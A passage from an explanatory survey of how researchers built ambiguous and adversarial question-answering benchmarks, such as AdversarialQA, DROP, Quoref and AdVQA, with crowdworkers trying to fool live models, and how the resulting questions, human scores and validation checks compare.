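In *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and colleagues (2022) looked for ambiguous questions in an existing dataset, VQA v2, starting from those that earlier workers had marked as ambiguous. They counted a question as ambiguous only if people's answers addressed different underlying questions, for example when some named the species of a thing and others its colour. Workers sorted the answers into groups and rewrote the question for each group so that only that group's answers fitted.

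A program first ranked the candidate questions by how evenly their answers fell into groups, to put the most promising first. Workers still judged only 307 of the 1,249 they examined to be ambiguous. After cleaning, the researchers kept 241, including some from a pilot. Many of the rejected questions had a clear meaning but asked about something the picture didn't show. This is further reason to doubt that asking workers to fool a robot in 2015 caused as much ambiguity as the workers' original labels suggest.

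Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) relied on experts to build *AmbiEnt*, the test in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*. Given a pair of sentences, a system must decide whether the first makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. For instance, "John and Anna are married" may or may not mean that they are a couple, since each could be married to someone else. The researchers wrote or selected 142 pairs themselves. To get more, they had a language model imitate pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and 37 linguistics students labelled the results and rewrote the ambiguous sentences.

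Of the 2,616 generated pairs that the students examined, 1,503 were kept. Only 35.2% of the final 1,645 pairs are ambiguous, and the rest serve as a control. Ordinary crowdworkers could recognise the ambiguity once it was spelled out, so experts were useful mainly for finding the readings. When nine crowdworkers labelled each ambiguous pair, their agreement was barely above chance, at 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On the rewritten pairs it rose to 0.67. They accepted 96.7% of the true readings, but also 46.7% of the decoys, which were close paraphrases.

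Crowdworkers can also look for ambiguous cases if they understand the request. In *In Search of Ambiguity*, Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021) showed workers a simple labelling question, "Is there a dog in this image?", and asked them to find pictures for which the right answer was unclear. The written request alone confused people, and some searched the web for optical illusions and other pictures that are ambiguous in general. The researchers had to add an example, such as a toy dog, but some workers then submitted more pictures of toy dogs.

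Fifteen workers who saw only the sample produced nine suitable pictures. Another fifteen, who also saw what earlier workers had found, produced fourteen. The numbers are small, but the workers' trouble with the request may explain why Hannan and colleagues had to define ambiguity and give examples. One worker's picture of a man looked like spam until the researchers recognised him as the television personality known as Dog the Bounty Hunter.

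Pradhan and colleagues then used such cases to improve the labelling instructions. In one version of the task, the requester wanted wolves and foxes to count as dogs, but not statues or cartoons. Workers labelled 70.1% of the images correctly without examples and 66.4% with randomly chosen examples. They reached 91.0% when the instructions included a few short tags for unclear cases, such as "robot dog", with the right label for each. Labelling pictures is easier than writing questions, but the result suggests that written criteria can be short if the requester knows where workers go wrong.

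### How newer models handle ambiguity

In 2023, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to write out the possible readings of ambiguous sentences. People judged its answers correct in 32% of cases. Later studies test whether a model detects an ambiguity and how it then responds.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions from the dataset of Min and colleagues, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked directly about ambiguity, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions. When given only the question, they almost always answered it. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions, and supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made models ask even less.

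These figures overstate how well the models recognised ambiguity, because most of them did worse on the unambiguous questions, and a model that called every question ambiguous would find all the ambiguous ones. The ten models were also old by the time of the study, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest, so the results may not hold for models released in 2026.

In another test, four models listed the ambiguities in management tasks. According to *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), about 96% of the ambiguities reported by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the four, were real. Imprecise language was the hardest type for all four models to spot: they found between 55% and 86% of these cases, but at least 87% of every other type.

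In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that models seldom ask users to clarify questions about images because their training favours answering. They built a benchmark in which a model can ask the user what an ambiguous question means. After training on automatically generated examples, models asked sensible questions and used the replies to answer more accurately.

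*AQuA* (2026), however, reserves asking the user for the last of its four levels of visual questions. The first level contains ordinary, unambiguous questions. At the second, a word like "this" is vague but the picture makes the meaning obvious, for instance when it shows a hot dog, and the model should just answer. At the third, a few readings are reasonable and the model should cover them all. At the fourth, there are too many possibilities to list, so the model should ask. A benchmark scored this way can include questions that the agreement check for ManyModalQA was meant to remove.

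## Letting the writer play against a live model: Beat the AI

Workers who wrote questions to fool the imaginary robots of 2015 and ManyModalQA never found out whether they had succeeded. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues gave workers a real model that answered each question immediately. Workers wrote 12,000 questions against each of three models, and the resulting dataset, AdversarialQA, contains only questions that fooled the model they were written against. The task was the same for all three models, but each model was stronger than the last, so the three sets also show how the model's strength affects the questions.

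### A round of the game

A worker saw a passage from SQuAD under the heading "Can you Beat the AI?", wrote a question about it, and highlighted the words in the passage that answered it. The model was given the passage and the question and picked out its own answer. A program compared the two answers. If they were similar enough, the model won, and the worker had to try again. Otherwise the worker won, and the question went on to validation.

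Workers earned $2 per task for writing up to five questions that the model answered incorrectly. The average task took about 9 minutes against the weakest model and 11 to 12 minutes against the others, or roughly $13 and $10 an hour, respectively.

The program measured similarity with a word-overlap score called F1:

F1 = 2 × (words in common) / (words in the worker's answer + words in the model's answer).

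The F1 score is 1 when the answers are identical and 0 when they share no words. The model won if it scored above 0.4. If the worker highlights "New York" and the model answers "New York City", the answers share two words, so F1 = 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.8, and the model wins. Bartolo and colleagues chose a low threshold after some trials so that workers couldn't win on such small differences.

But the rule can also pick the wrong winner. Suppose a worker asks when the ferry in the invented Orrin passage stopped running, and highlights "in 1962, three years after the bridge opened" as the answer. The model answers "1962", which is right but matches only one of the worker's eight words, so F1 = 2 × 1 / (8 + 1) = 0.22, and the worker wins. In general, a correct one-word answer inside a highlighted stretch of n words scores 2/(n + 1). The model wins if the worker highlights three words, which gives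 0.5, but loses if the worker highlights four or more.

The rule can also err in the model's favour. Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe playing a later version of the game with the same rule in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*. They asked what a film producer had been working on, and the answer was a sequel to *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*. The model gave the original film's title, which was wrong but shared enough words with the right answer for the model to win.

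### Stronger opponents, lower human scores

The weakest adversary, BiDAF, was an older type of neural network. BERT and RoBERTa were language models that had already learned from large amounts of ordinary text. The team trained all three on SQuAD to answer questions. People other than the writers answered the questions in the validation and test portions of each set, and a question counted as answerable if at least one of three people matched the writer's answer.

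| Adversary | Adversary's F1 on SQuAD | Claimed fooling rate | Answerable by others | Human F1 on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5 | 59.4% | 87.95% | 78.5 |
| BERT | 90.3 | 47.1% | 85.41% | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 93.6 | 44.0% | 82.63% | 73.7 |

Multiplying the claimed fooling rates by the answerable shares gives rough validated rates of 52%, 40% and 36%.

Stronger models were harder to fool, and the questions that fooled them were harder for people. The 1.6-point difference between human scores on the questions written against BiDAF and those written against BERT could be chance, since each test set had 1,000 questions. But human scores on the validation questions also fell as the models got stronger, from 76.9 to 74.3 to 72.0. When simple tricks stop working, writers have to use more complicated ones, and some of these also fool people.

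Someone who highlights "in 1962" when the writer highlighted "1962" loses part of the F1 score, so a human F1 of 73.7 doesn't mean that people misunderstood 26% of the questions. Answers got longer as the adversaries got stronger, from an average of 2.9 words with BiDAF to 3.2 with RoBERTa, compared with 2.6 in SQuAD. Longer answers leave more room to disagree about where they begin and end, which may explain part of the fall in human scores.

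However, the team discarded the questions that none of the three people could answer, then scored one of the three at random. On the remaining test questions, people matched the writer's answer exactly 62.6%, 63.9% and 58.7% of the time. Counting the discarded questions as failures would lower these figures to about 55%, 55% and 49%.

### Hard or faulty?

Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge that as adversaries improve, it becomes harder to separate a dataset's quality from the difficulty of its questions. A sound question that only half of all readers get right passes the answerability check 87.5% of the time, and so does an easy question with two equally good interpretations. Among questions of either kind that pass, a randomly chosen checker agrees with the writer 57% of the time (0.5/0.875), so these rates can't distinguish the ambiguous question from the hard one.

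Looking at the other answers may not show whether a question was bad or just too hard, either. People will give the same answer if they all choose the reading that the writer didn't intend, but also if they all fall for the same trap in a sound question. Telling these cases apart would require showing readers both answers and asking whether only one is right, which the answerability check didn't do. The questions it counted as unanswerable, 12% to 17% of each set, are therefore an unknown mixture of bad questions and good ones that were too hard, as the team acknowledges.

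The team had other safeguards against bad questions. Of 1,386 workers who completed a training exercise, 752 qualified. The team then read a sample of each worker's tasks, such as 11 out of 100, and disqualified 99 workers and discarded all their work because too many of their questions were poor. But a worker could stay qualified with a success rate of 80%, so some faulty questions could still get through.

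### How the questions changed

The team sorted 100 questions from each set by what a reader must do to answer them. The passage stated the answer in nearly the same words as the question for 57% of the SQuAD questions, but for only 8% of those written against BiDAF. Workers writing against BiDAF paraphrased more and asked more questions that required several steps of inference or outside knowledge. For example, a passage lists the actors in the film *Stormy Monday*, and a worker asks which musician appeared in it. To answer, a reader has to know that Sting is a musician.

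The longest run of words that a question shared with its passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD, 2.2 in the BiDAF set and 2.0 in the RoBERTa set. Workers also asked for fewer dates, names and numbers, which models were good at finding. Some changes depended on the model. Comparisons, such as which of two people won an election first, made up 11% of the questions written against BiDAF but 1% of those against BERT and 3% against RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues think BiDAF was probably worse at comparisons, so workers who could see its answers had reason to ask for more comparisons.

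Written instructions on the screen also influenced the workers. Each question had to have only one valid answer and be about the content of the passage, and the worker had to highlight the shortest correct answer. This last rule forbade winning with an overlong answer, though the program didn't enforce it. The screen also warned workers that the AI was "quite smart" and told them to avoid words from the paragraph.

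Some of the drop in shared words may therefore have come from that advice. It probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because SQuAD's workers had also been told to use their own words, although they had no model to beat and so less reason to follow the advice. Still, the two projects used different workers, training and checks, and Bartolo and colleagues did not collect a comparison set without a model. A randomized study made that comparison in 2021.

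### The same model, trained again

Chance determines a neural network's starting values and the order of its training examples. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each adversary ten times on the same data, changing only these random choices. The original models had answered none of the test questions exactly right. On average, the retrained copies answered 11.6% exactly right for BiDAF, 18.9% for BERT, and 16.1% for RoBERTa.

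So between a ninth and a fifth of the questions were hard for the copy the workers played against but not for an average new copy of the same model. Most of the difficulty remained after retraining, though. New copies of BERT scored far below the 82.7% that BERT had achieved on SQuAD. The team suggests using several models at once as adversaries, so that a question has to exploit more than one model's quirks. Researchers later retested the questions on other models to see how far the difficulty extended.

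### Games with a prescribed subject: DROP and Quoref

*Beat the AI* let workers make questions difficult in any way they chose. Some earlier datasets had combined a live adversary with rules about what the questions should test. For *DROP*, Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) wanted questions that required arithmetic, counting, sorting or comparison. They showed workers examples of each type and let them submit only questions that BiDAF got wrong. They describe the adversary as a way "to teach crowd workers to avoid easy questions".

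BiDAF could only copy an answer from the passage, but 45% of the training questions had answers that didn't appear there, such as the difference between two prices. It was bound to fail on these, so the instructions had given workers an easy way to beat it.

People marked only 0.7% of DROP's validation and test questions as invalid, and human F1 was 96.4, far above the 78.5 for the questions written against BiDAF in *Beat the AI*. But the 96.4 comes from members of the DROP team, who received credit for matching any of several recorded answers. Most of DROP's answers are also numbers, so there is no doubt about where they start and end. We therefore can't tell from the two human scores which approach produces clearer questions.

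Quoref also combined a rule with an adversary, BERT. Dasigi and colleagues examined 100 Quoref questions and found that 78 required working out which expressions referred to the same thing. The other 22 could be answered without this step. For example, one passage mentions only one city, Bristol, and then says that "the city" was bombed, so a reader can say which city was bombed without connecting the two expressions.

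The adversary also failed to screen out a shortcut that models could learn from Quoref itself. Many Wikipedia passages have one main character, who is often the answer. The answer was the first or most frequently mentioned name in 51% of the questions that a newly trained BERT answered correctly, but in only 12% of those it got wrong. The adversary had been trained on SQuAD, where this shortcut may have been less useful, so workers got no warning when a question could be answered this way. *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) concludes that high scores on Quoref don't necessarily show that a model has the intended skill. Models that did well on Quoref did considerably worse on a sample dataset built to contain fewer such shortcuts.

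### Quiz writers who could see the model's reasons

The question writers in *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) were Quizbowl enthusiasts. In this academic quiz, players interrupt a paragraph of clues, ordered from obscure to easy, as soon as they know the answer. As the writers worked, the screen displayed the model's five best guesses, highlighted the words that influenced the model most, and showed how early in the question it reached the right answer.

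In one example, a writer working on a question about the composer Johannes Brahms mentions Karl Ferdinand Pohl. The model immediately guesses Brahms, whose Wikipedia page contains Pohl's name. The writer then describes Pohl as the archivist of a Viennese music society, and the model guesses Chopin. Later the model recognises the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", so the writer gives the title in German.

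Writers could submit a question even if it failed to fool the model. The researchers collected 1,213 questions from 115 people, then tested 60 of these questions and 60 ordinary championship questions on experienced players. Players answered 89.7% of the new questions correctly and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They also answered the new ones earlier. A model that none of the writers had played against answered 54.1% of ordinary questions correctly, but 32.4% of the first batch of new ones.

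This is stronger evidence of a difference between people and models than the *Beat the AI* results. But other writers wrote the ordinary questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the live model. These players were also experts, and the game let writers remove the familiar clues that a computer could look up. Writers said in interviews that the tool was most useful for showing them which clues were overused.

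The choice of adversary mattered here too. Questions written to fool a search program, which matched words with earlier questions, also fooled neural networks, but questions written to fool a neural network hardly affected the search program. Some of these exploited the network's tendency to go wrong when a question contained an unfamiliar clue, whereas the search program ignored such clues.

Showing the model's reasons doesn't help every writer. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Challenge AI's Mind*, asked crowdworkers to write sentences that would fool a program for detecting positive or negative feelings. Some saw coloured highlights on the words that had influenced the program, and could start by editing a sentence that had already fooled it. They worked about 14% faster than those without this help, but both groups succeeded about 38% of the time. Fu and colleagues suspect that workers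 didn't understand the highlights.

### Measuring the difference between people and models

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, proposed a score for questions that skilled people can answer but models can't. It starts from a standard formula in educational testing for the chance that someone answers a question correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ))).

Here β is the person's or model's skill, θ is the question's difficulty, and γ is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker participants. Someone whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The researchers estimate all three quantities from people's and models' answers, then calculate

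AdvScore = μ/(1 + δ) × (1 + κ).

The main term, μ, is the probability that a skilled person answers correctly minus the probability that a skilled model does. The score falls if the best human participants' predicted chances of answering correctly vary widely (δ) and rises if the question separates participants well (κ = 1 − e^(−γ)).

The δ term is meant to penalize ambiguous questions, but the formula makes it bad at detecting them. Sung and colleagues say that an ambiguous question should have a γ near zero. Their example is a question that asks for the capital of Georgia without saying whether it means the country or the US state. When γ is near zero, everyone's predicted chance of answering correctly is about 50%, so the best people's chances don't vary and δ is also near zero. The question still gets a low score, because people and models have the same predicted chance and μ is therefore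 near zero.

On this measure, the *Trick Me If You Can* questions scored 0.13, so they still favoured people on average. They had the highest score of the four datasets when the researchers counted only models from 2020, but their score dropped sharply as the researchers added newer models. Another dataset, Bamboogle, scored −0.21, so its questions were easier for models than for people. When asked who directed the highest-grossing film, one person wrote "No idea", while GPT-4 correctly answered James Cameron.

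AdvQA, the researchers' own new dataset, had the highest score, 0.31. They had first tried crowdworkers, who often wrote ambiguous or badly formed questions, such as who led the final siege of Constantinople. To get clearer questions, they turned to expert trivia writers. These writers could see live models' answers, but the researchers still had editors and quiz players look for faults, and kept only 182 of the 399 submitted questions.

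### Points and penalties

*CommonsenseQA 2.0* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2022) used a points system to influence what people wrote. Players wrote yes/no questions or statements, such as whether a playing card can cut soft cheese. They got 5 points for fooling the model and up to 8 more for using two suggested phrases. If the model was right, they still got 3 points.

Players could also lie about whether the model was right. If validators' answers led to a different final answer, the player lost 2 points. That still left 3 of the 5 points for a claimed win, the same as for an honest defeat, and a player who had used both phrases could come out well ahead. So the penalty, as described, was too small to make lying unprofitable unless the player also lost the original points. The team had other defences, including removing players whose questions failed too often.

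Small changes to the game affected the questions. In the ten days after players were first shown charts of their performance, the fooling rate was 35%, up from 26.8% in the ten days before. The team also began sending players daily notices about rejected or disputed questions and deducting 3 points for rejected ones. After the notices began, validators agreed with players 4.8 percentage points more often, but the questions became easier for models, and the best model's accuracy rose from 66% to almost 70%. Talmor and colleagues think players had become reluctant to write questions that might be too hard for validators.

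Retraining the adversary on players' questions had the opposite effect. Over five rounds, the best model's accuracy on newly written questions fell from 74% to 66%, even though players weren't trying to fool that model. These comparisons are over time, so other changes in the game or its players may have contributed. Still, the result of the notices illustrates the problem with *Beat the AI*'s answerability check. A penalty for disagreement discourages hard questions as well as faulty ones.

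The final dataset contains 14,343 of the 144,682 questions written, about one in ten. The majority answer among people was right on 94.1% of them, and the best model tested at the time was right on 70.2%.

### The game from the writers' side

Romero Diaz and colleagues, three annotators with postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing, wrote 100 questions for a 2022 competition. The system credited them with 45 wins. They found ten more cases in which the model was wrong but was scored as the winner because of word overlap, and two in which their own highlighting mistakes had given them false wins.

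An annotator working alone took about 25 minutes per win, even though all three annotators could skip unpromising passages. Pairs took 46 minutes of combined time per win and the trio took 73, because they often disagreed about what would fool the model.

The annotators learned that the model tended to give short answers, so they asked for the "full location" of a story instead of just where it was set. They also asked questions that combined distant parts of a passage, required common sense, or used the language of a five-year-old. Many of these tactics produced questions that nobody would naturally ask. One begins, "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass", and continues for another 17 words. The annotators recommend scoring questions for naturalness, because a rule that checks only the model's answer gives writers no reason to make their questions natural.

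### Giving writers an assistant

When an adversary is very strong, most attempts to fool it are wasted. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to different ways of writing questions. Some had no adversary. Others saw a strong model's answers and could earn a bonus for fooling it, but they could also submit questions that didn't fool it. In some versions, a second AI model suggested questions, which workers could accept, edit or ignore.

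The adversary and bonus roughly tripled the validated fooling rate, from 0.63% with standard collection to 1.86%. Both rates are far below those in *Beat the AI*, where workers faced weaker models and had to keep trying until they won. Workers spent a median of 57 seconds on a question with standard collection and 62 seconds with the adversary, so they apparently didn't try much harder for the bonus.

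The rate reached 9.53% with the best version of an assistant that suggested both questions and answers. In another version, workers needed about 11 minutes for each validated success, compared with 81 minutes when they played against the adversary without help.

The assistant also raised the fooling rate among workers who weren't trying to fool a model. In one version of standard collection, workers saw no adversary and got no bonus, but the assistant offered them the suggestions that a question-answering model had handled worst. Their validated fooling rate was 4.02%, more than twice that of workers who played the game without an assistant. Giving workers a difficult draft to edit raised the rate more than the instruction, the live answers and the bonus combined.

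## Replacing the imaginary robot with a real one: adversarial visual questions in 2021

By 2021, the best systems were approaching human scores on VQA v2, whose questions workers had originally written to stump an imaginary robot. Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* that anyone who tried these systems could see they still failed often. The team asked workers to write new questions about photographs from the same MS COCO collection, this time to fool a real model, MoViE+MCAN, which had won the 2020 competition on VQA v2. The new dataset, AdVQA, contains 28,522 questions, all of which fooled the model.

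### From a claimed win to a test question

Workers on Mechanical Turk saw a photograph, typed a question and immediately got the model's answer. They decided for themselves whether the answer was wrong. They could finish the task after fooling the model once or after ten questions, and could skip a photograph after three failures. A magnifier let them enlarge any part of the photograph. To qualify, they had to look through 11 examples of valid and invalid questions and pass a quiz. They earned a bonus only if two other people confirmed that the question was valid and the model's answer was wrong.

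In the second stage, two other workers saw the photograph, the question and the model's answer. They judged whether the answer was correct and whether the image was necessary and sufficient to answer the question. "What is the capital of USA?" is invalid because nobody needs the picture to answer it, and "What is the person doing?" is invalid if the picture shows no people, or several people doing different things. If the two workers disagreed, a third decided. The instructions for the 2015 collection had also asked for questions that a human would need the image to answer, but nobody had checked the questions one by one.

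In the third stage, ten people answered each question, as for VQA v2. They could also mark a question "unanswerable" if it was ambiguous or the picture didn't contain the answer. The team mixed in questions with known answers and barred anyone who failed three times.

Workers wrote 75,669 questions and claimed that 43.71% of them fooled the model. After validation, the rate was 37.69%, or 28,522 questions. About one claim in seven was rejected, either because the model was right or because the question was invalid. Sheng and colleagues report that a validated success took about five attempts and just under four minutes on average. They must have counted attempts differently from questions, since workers wrote only about 2.7 questions per validated success.

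### Small details, numbers and lettering

Sheng and colleagues set questions from the two datasets side by side. Three models that had not served as the adversary answered all the VQA v2 questions below correctly and all the AdVQA questions incorrectly:

| VQA v2 question | AdVQA question about the same photograph | Right answer | Models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many cats are in the image? | What brand is the tv? | LG | Sony, Samsung, Samsung |
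| Does the cat look happy? | How many cartoon drawings are present on the cat's tie? | 4 | 1, 1, 2 |
| What kind of floor is the man sitting on? | Did someone else take this picture? | No | Yes, yes, yes |

The VQA v2 questions are about the main things in the picture. The first two AdVQA questions are about details a person might need the magnifier to see, and the third requires working out how someone took the photograph.

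The team chose these examples to illustrate the change, but the whole dataset shows a similar one. The answer is a number for 41.91% of the AdVQA test questions, compared with 12.31% in VQA v2, and the share of yes/no questions fell from 38.36% to 17.89%. A program that reads text in images could find the answer to 15.4% of the validation questions. The questions average 7.8 words, up from 6.3, partly because workers had to specify which person or object they meant. About half of the answers never occur in the VQA v2 training data.

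Workers in 2015 asked counting questions fairly often but rarely asked about text. In 2021, workers could see the model miscount or misread a sign and then ask more questions of that kind. The photographs probably don't explain the change, since both datasets use images from MS COCO. But the 2021 workers also had a magnifier, a bonus and a definition of a valid question, and Sheng and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without the model. The effect of the model's live answers is therefore uncertain.

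### Why people agreed more often

In *Beat the AI*, the questions that fooled the strongest model were also the hardest for people. In contrast, people scored higher on AdVQA than on VQA v2. When Sheng and colleagues scored people's answers against one another, people got 91.18% on the AdVQA test set and 80.78% on the VQA v2 test set. The difference was much smaller on the validation sets, 87.53% against 84.73%.

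Sheng and colleagues suggest that the two datasets may have had different procedures and requirements for the people answering, or that the difference is noise. They also suggest that workers asked more specific questions because they had to decide clearly whether the model had failed, which requires knowing the right answer.

The validation stage is a more likely reason for the ten-point difference than noise or the mix of answer types, because it removed vague questions that VQA v2 would have kept. Putting the VQA v2 questions through the same validation would test this explanation. Noise is unlikely to produce a difference that large across more than 23,000 test questions. The mix of answer types doesn't explain it, because people would have scored about 81% on AdVQA if they had agreed as often on each type as they did in the first VQA dataset.

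People agreed more on AdVQA questions by one measure but not by another. At least three of the ten people gave the same answer on 97.7% of the AdVQA validation questions, compared with 93.4% in VQA v2. Three matching answers earn 90% credit under the official scoring rule, after averaging. But all ten people agreed on only 27.2% of the AdVQA questions. For the same mix of answer types, the rates that Gurari and Grauman found in the first VQA dataset would give about 32%.

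One question in a random sample from AdVQA is "How many people can be seen in the room?" Five people answered 6, three answered 7, one answered 5 and one answered 8. The question is clear and presumably has one correct answer, but the people in the room are hard to count. The official scoring rule gives full credit for 6 and nearly full credit for 7, so it hides much of this disagreement.

### Faults that the checks missed

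The team calls questions "others" if their answer isn't yes, no or a number. The most common answer to these questions in the validation set was "unanswerable", and a program that always gives this answer scores 9.29% on them. So for at least 9% of these questions, one or more people answered "unanswerable" even though validators had judged that the picture was enough to answer them.

This doesn't mean that 9% of the questions are faulty. If only one person marks a question unanswerable, that answer earns about a third of the credit, and that person may have missed a small detail. The other answers are spread over so many words that an answer can be the most common without being frequent. Still, these questions exaggerate the gap between people and models, because people apparently earn credit for agreeing that a question is unanswerable, whereas the models didn't have that answer in their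 vocabulary.

The adversary scored 10.33% on the test set even though the validators had judged every one of its answers wrong, which also suggests that some faults remain. It scored about 0.1% on questions where all ten people agreed, so nearly all of its points came from questions where they disagreed. For at least a tenth of the test questions, then, someone gave the same answer as the model. Some of these people may have made the same mistake as the model, but others may have given a reasonable answer that the validators had rejected.

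### The adversary and its retrained twin

Sheng and colleagues trained the adversary's architecture again three times from different random starting points and averaged the results. They also tested other models:

| System | VQA v2 | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.78 | 91.18 |
| The adversary | 73.56 | 10.33 |
| Same architecture, retrained | 71.36 | 26.64 |
| VisualBERT | 70.37 | 28.70 |
| M4C, which can read text in images | 67.66 | 33.52 |
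| BERT, given only the question | 39.47 | 26.90 |

The retrained copies were slightly worse than the adversary on VQA v2 but 16 points better on AdVQA. They had the same design as the adversary and nearly the same general ability, so much of this difference must come from mistakes that only the adversary made. Ranking models by their AdVQA scores would therefore put the adversary far too low.

The team offers another possible reason for the 16 points. During training, they saved several versions of each model and kept the one that did best on the AdVQA validation set. They couldn't do this for the adversary, because they needed it to collect the questions. But this advantage was probably small. Even training VisualBERT directly on the validation questions raised its test score by only 4.4 points, and choosing a version by its score on those questions should help less.

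Most of the difficulty, however, carried over to the retrained copies. They scored 45 points lower on AdVQA than on VQA v2, while the adversary scored 63 points lower. Models with quite different designs did about as badly. M4C did best, which fits the finding that many questions require reading.

It is less clear what the low scores measure. A program that is given only the type of answer required (yes/no, a number or something else) and always replies "no", "2" or "unanswerable", respectively, scores 27.39%. Most of the models that were given the photographs scored no higher. On yes/no questions, always answering "no" scores 62.28%, compared with 52.74% for the retrained copies.

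Models can do worse than this crude strategy because of how the questions were selected. A yes/no question that the adversary answers "yes" enters the dataset only if the right answer is "no". Other models with similar training are likely to answer "yes" too, so they repeat the adversary's mistakes more often than a program that ignores the picture does. A low score therefore partly reflects how much a model resembles the adversary.

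### Three adversaries over three rounds

In *Adversarial VQA*, also from 2021, Li, Lei and colleagues tried to avoid depending on a single model. For each question, their system randomly picked LXMERT, UNITER-Base or the larger UNITER-Large to answer. Workers still saw instructions to fool a "smart VQA robot". They had five attempts per image and judged each answer "definitely correct", "definitely wrong" or "not sure". Only "definitely wrong" counted as fooling the model.

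The team collected questions in three rounds and retrained the models on the new questions after each of the first two. They used photographs from the web at first and added social media images and film stills in the third round, so the images didn't overlap with those in VQA v2.

| Round | Claimed fooling rate | Validated fooling rate | Human score on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.9% | 35.2% | 75.14 |
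| 2 | 56.1% | 49.0% | 78.83 |
| 3 | 50.7% | 34.4% | 81.15 |

Li and colleagues give conflicting counts of the verified questions, such as 38,700 and 45,600 for the first round, so the validated rates are uncertain. But the claimed rates and the number of attempts also suggest that retraining didn't make the models harder to fool. Workers needed about 1.6 attempts per image in the first round, 1.5 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The team suspects that workers learned the models' weaknesses faster than the models learned from the new questions.

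Human scores rose from round to round, whereas in *Beat the AI* they fell as the adversaries got stronger. By this measure, later questions were not harder for people. Scores may have risen because workers asked more questions with numerical answers, which can be worded in fewer ways. In samples of 300 questions per round, the share that involved counting rose from 23.3% to 35.3%. On average, 15.4% involved reading text and 18.7% involved small objects. Workers in both projects thus targeted similar weaknesses, although the photographs and the adversaries were different.

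Before training on any of the new questions, models of the three adversary types scored between 18.81% and 20.55% on the combined test set. BUTD, an older model that had never been an adversary, scored 19.71%. Models that had not been adversaries had a much larger advantage on AdVQA. Randomly choosing which model workers tried to fool may have kept them from exploiting the quirks of a single model. It also spread the disadvantage across the three adversaries, since each faced only about a third of the questions. Training on all three rounds raised the scores of these four models only to between 22.78% and 24.78%.

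People scored 78.15% on the combined test set, 13 points lower than on AdVQA. Looser validation may be one reason. Nobody checked separately whether each question needed the image and could be answered from it. Nine people answered each question that had fooled a model, and the team excluded it from the test set if more than three of them gave the model's answer or if no two answers agreed. A question could therefore stay in when three people had given the model's answer, which is enough to earn 90% credit under the official scoring rule. The images and the way the human score was estimated may also have contributed.

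### Scores since 2021

Models have since improved considerably on AdVQA. Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, tested the model OFA-Large, which scored 77.79% on VQA v2 alone and 74.79% on a mixture with 10% AdVQA questions. If the VQA v2 questions were equally hard in both tests, OFA-Large scored about 48% on the AdVQA questions, because 0.9 × 77.79 + 0.1 × 47.8 = 74.79. This is a rough estimate, since an error of half a point in the VQA v2 score would change the estimate by 4.5 points.

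In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) tested PaliGemma-3B, a small model from Google, on 10,000 AdVQA questions. It scored 30.46% without further training and 49.82% after ordinary training on VQA v2. The best of several training methods reached 50.99%. The ordinarily trained version scored 86.29% on VQA v2, so the AdVQA questions were still much harder for it, even though nobody had written them to fool this model.

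Other researchers use AdVQA to test whether a model can decline questions it is likely to get wrong. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues, 2025) tested a model called BEiT-3, which could decline questions to keep its error rate at 1%. With ordinary training, it could answer 32.2% of the questions when all came from VQA v2, but only 2.6% when two thirds came from AdVQA. In that mixture, it could answer almost no questions about numbers.

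OFA-Large, PaliGemma-3B and BEiT-3 are small compared with the frontier models of 2025 and 2026, so these results don't show how well the strongest current systems would do. Changes in scoring also make progress harder to follow. *SIEVES* (2026) uses the AdVQA validation questions but accepts only the most common human answer. Under this rule, the answer 7 to the question about the people in the room would get no credit, although it got nearly full credit in 2021.

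## Separating the attempt to fool from success: a randomized study

If a dataset contains only questions that fooled a model, they may be hard because trying to fool the model led workers to write harder questions, or because workers wrote much the same questions as usual and the builders kept the hardest. *Beat the AI* and the visual datasets of 2021 can't show which happened, because their builders collected no comparable questions without a model. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) collected such questions in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*.

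### Three groups of writers

Workers read the opening of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about it and highlighted the answers. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a newer language model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model present. Random assignment matters because people who choose to try to fool a model may be more motivated or more skilled than those who don't.

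All three groups saw the same passages and earned the same base pay, 75 cents for five questions. Workers with an adversary saw its answer to each question and earned another 15 cents whenever it was wrong under the F1 rule from *Beat the AI*, so fooling it every time doubled their pay. They didn't have to fool it, and the researchers kept the questions it answered correctly. The study produced more than 150,000 questions and cost about $50,000, or roughly 33 cents a question.

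### Three matched sets

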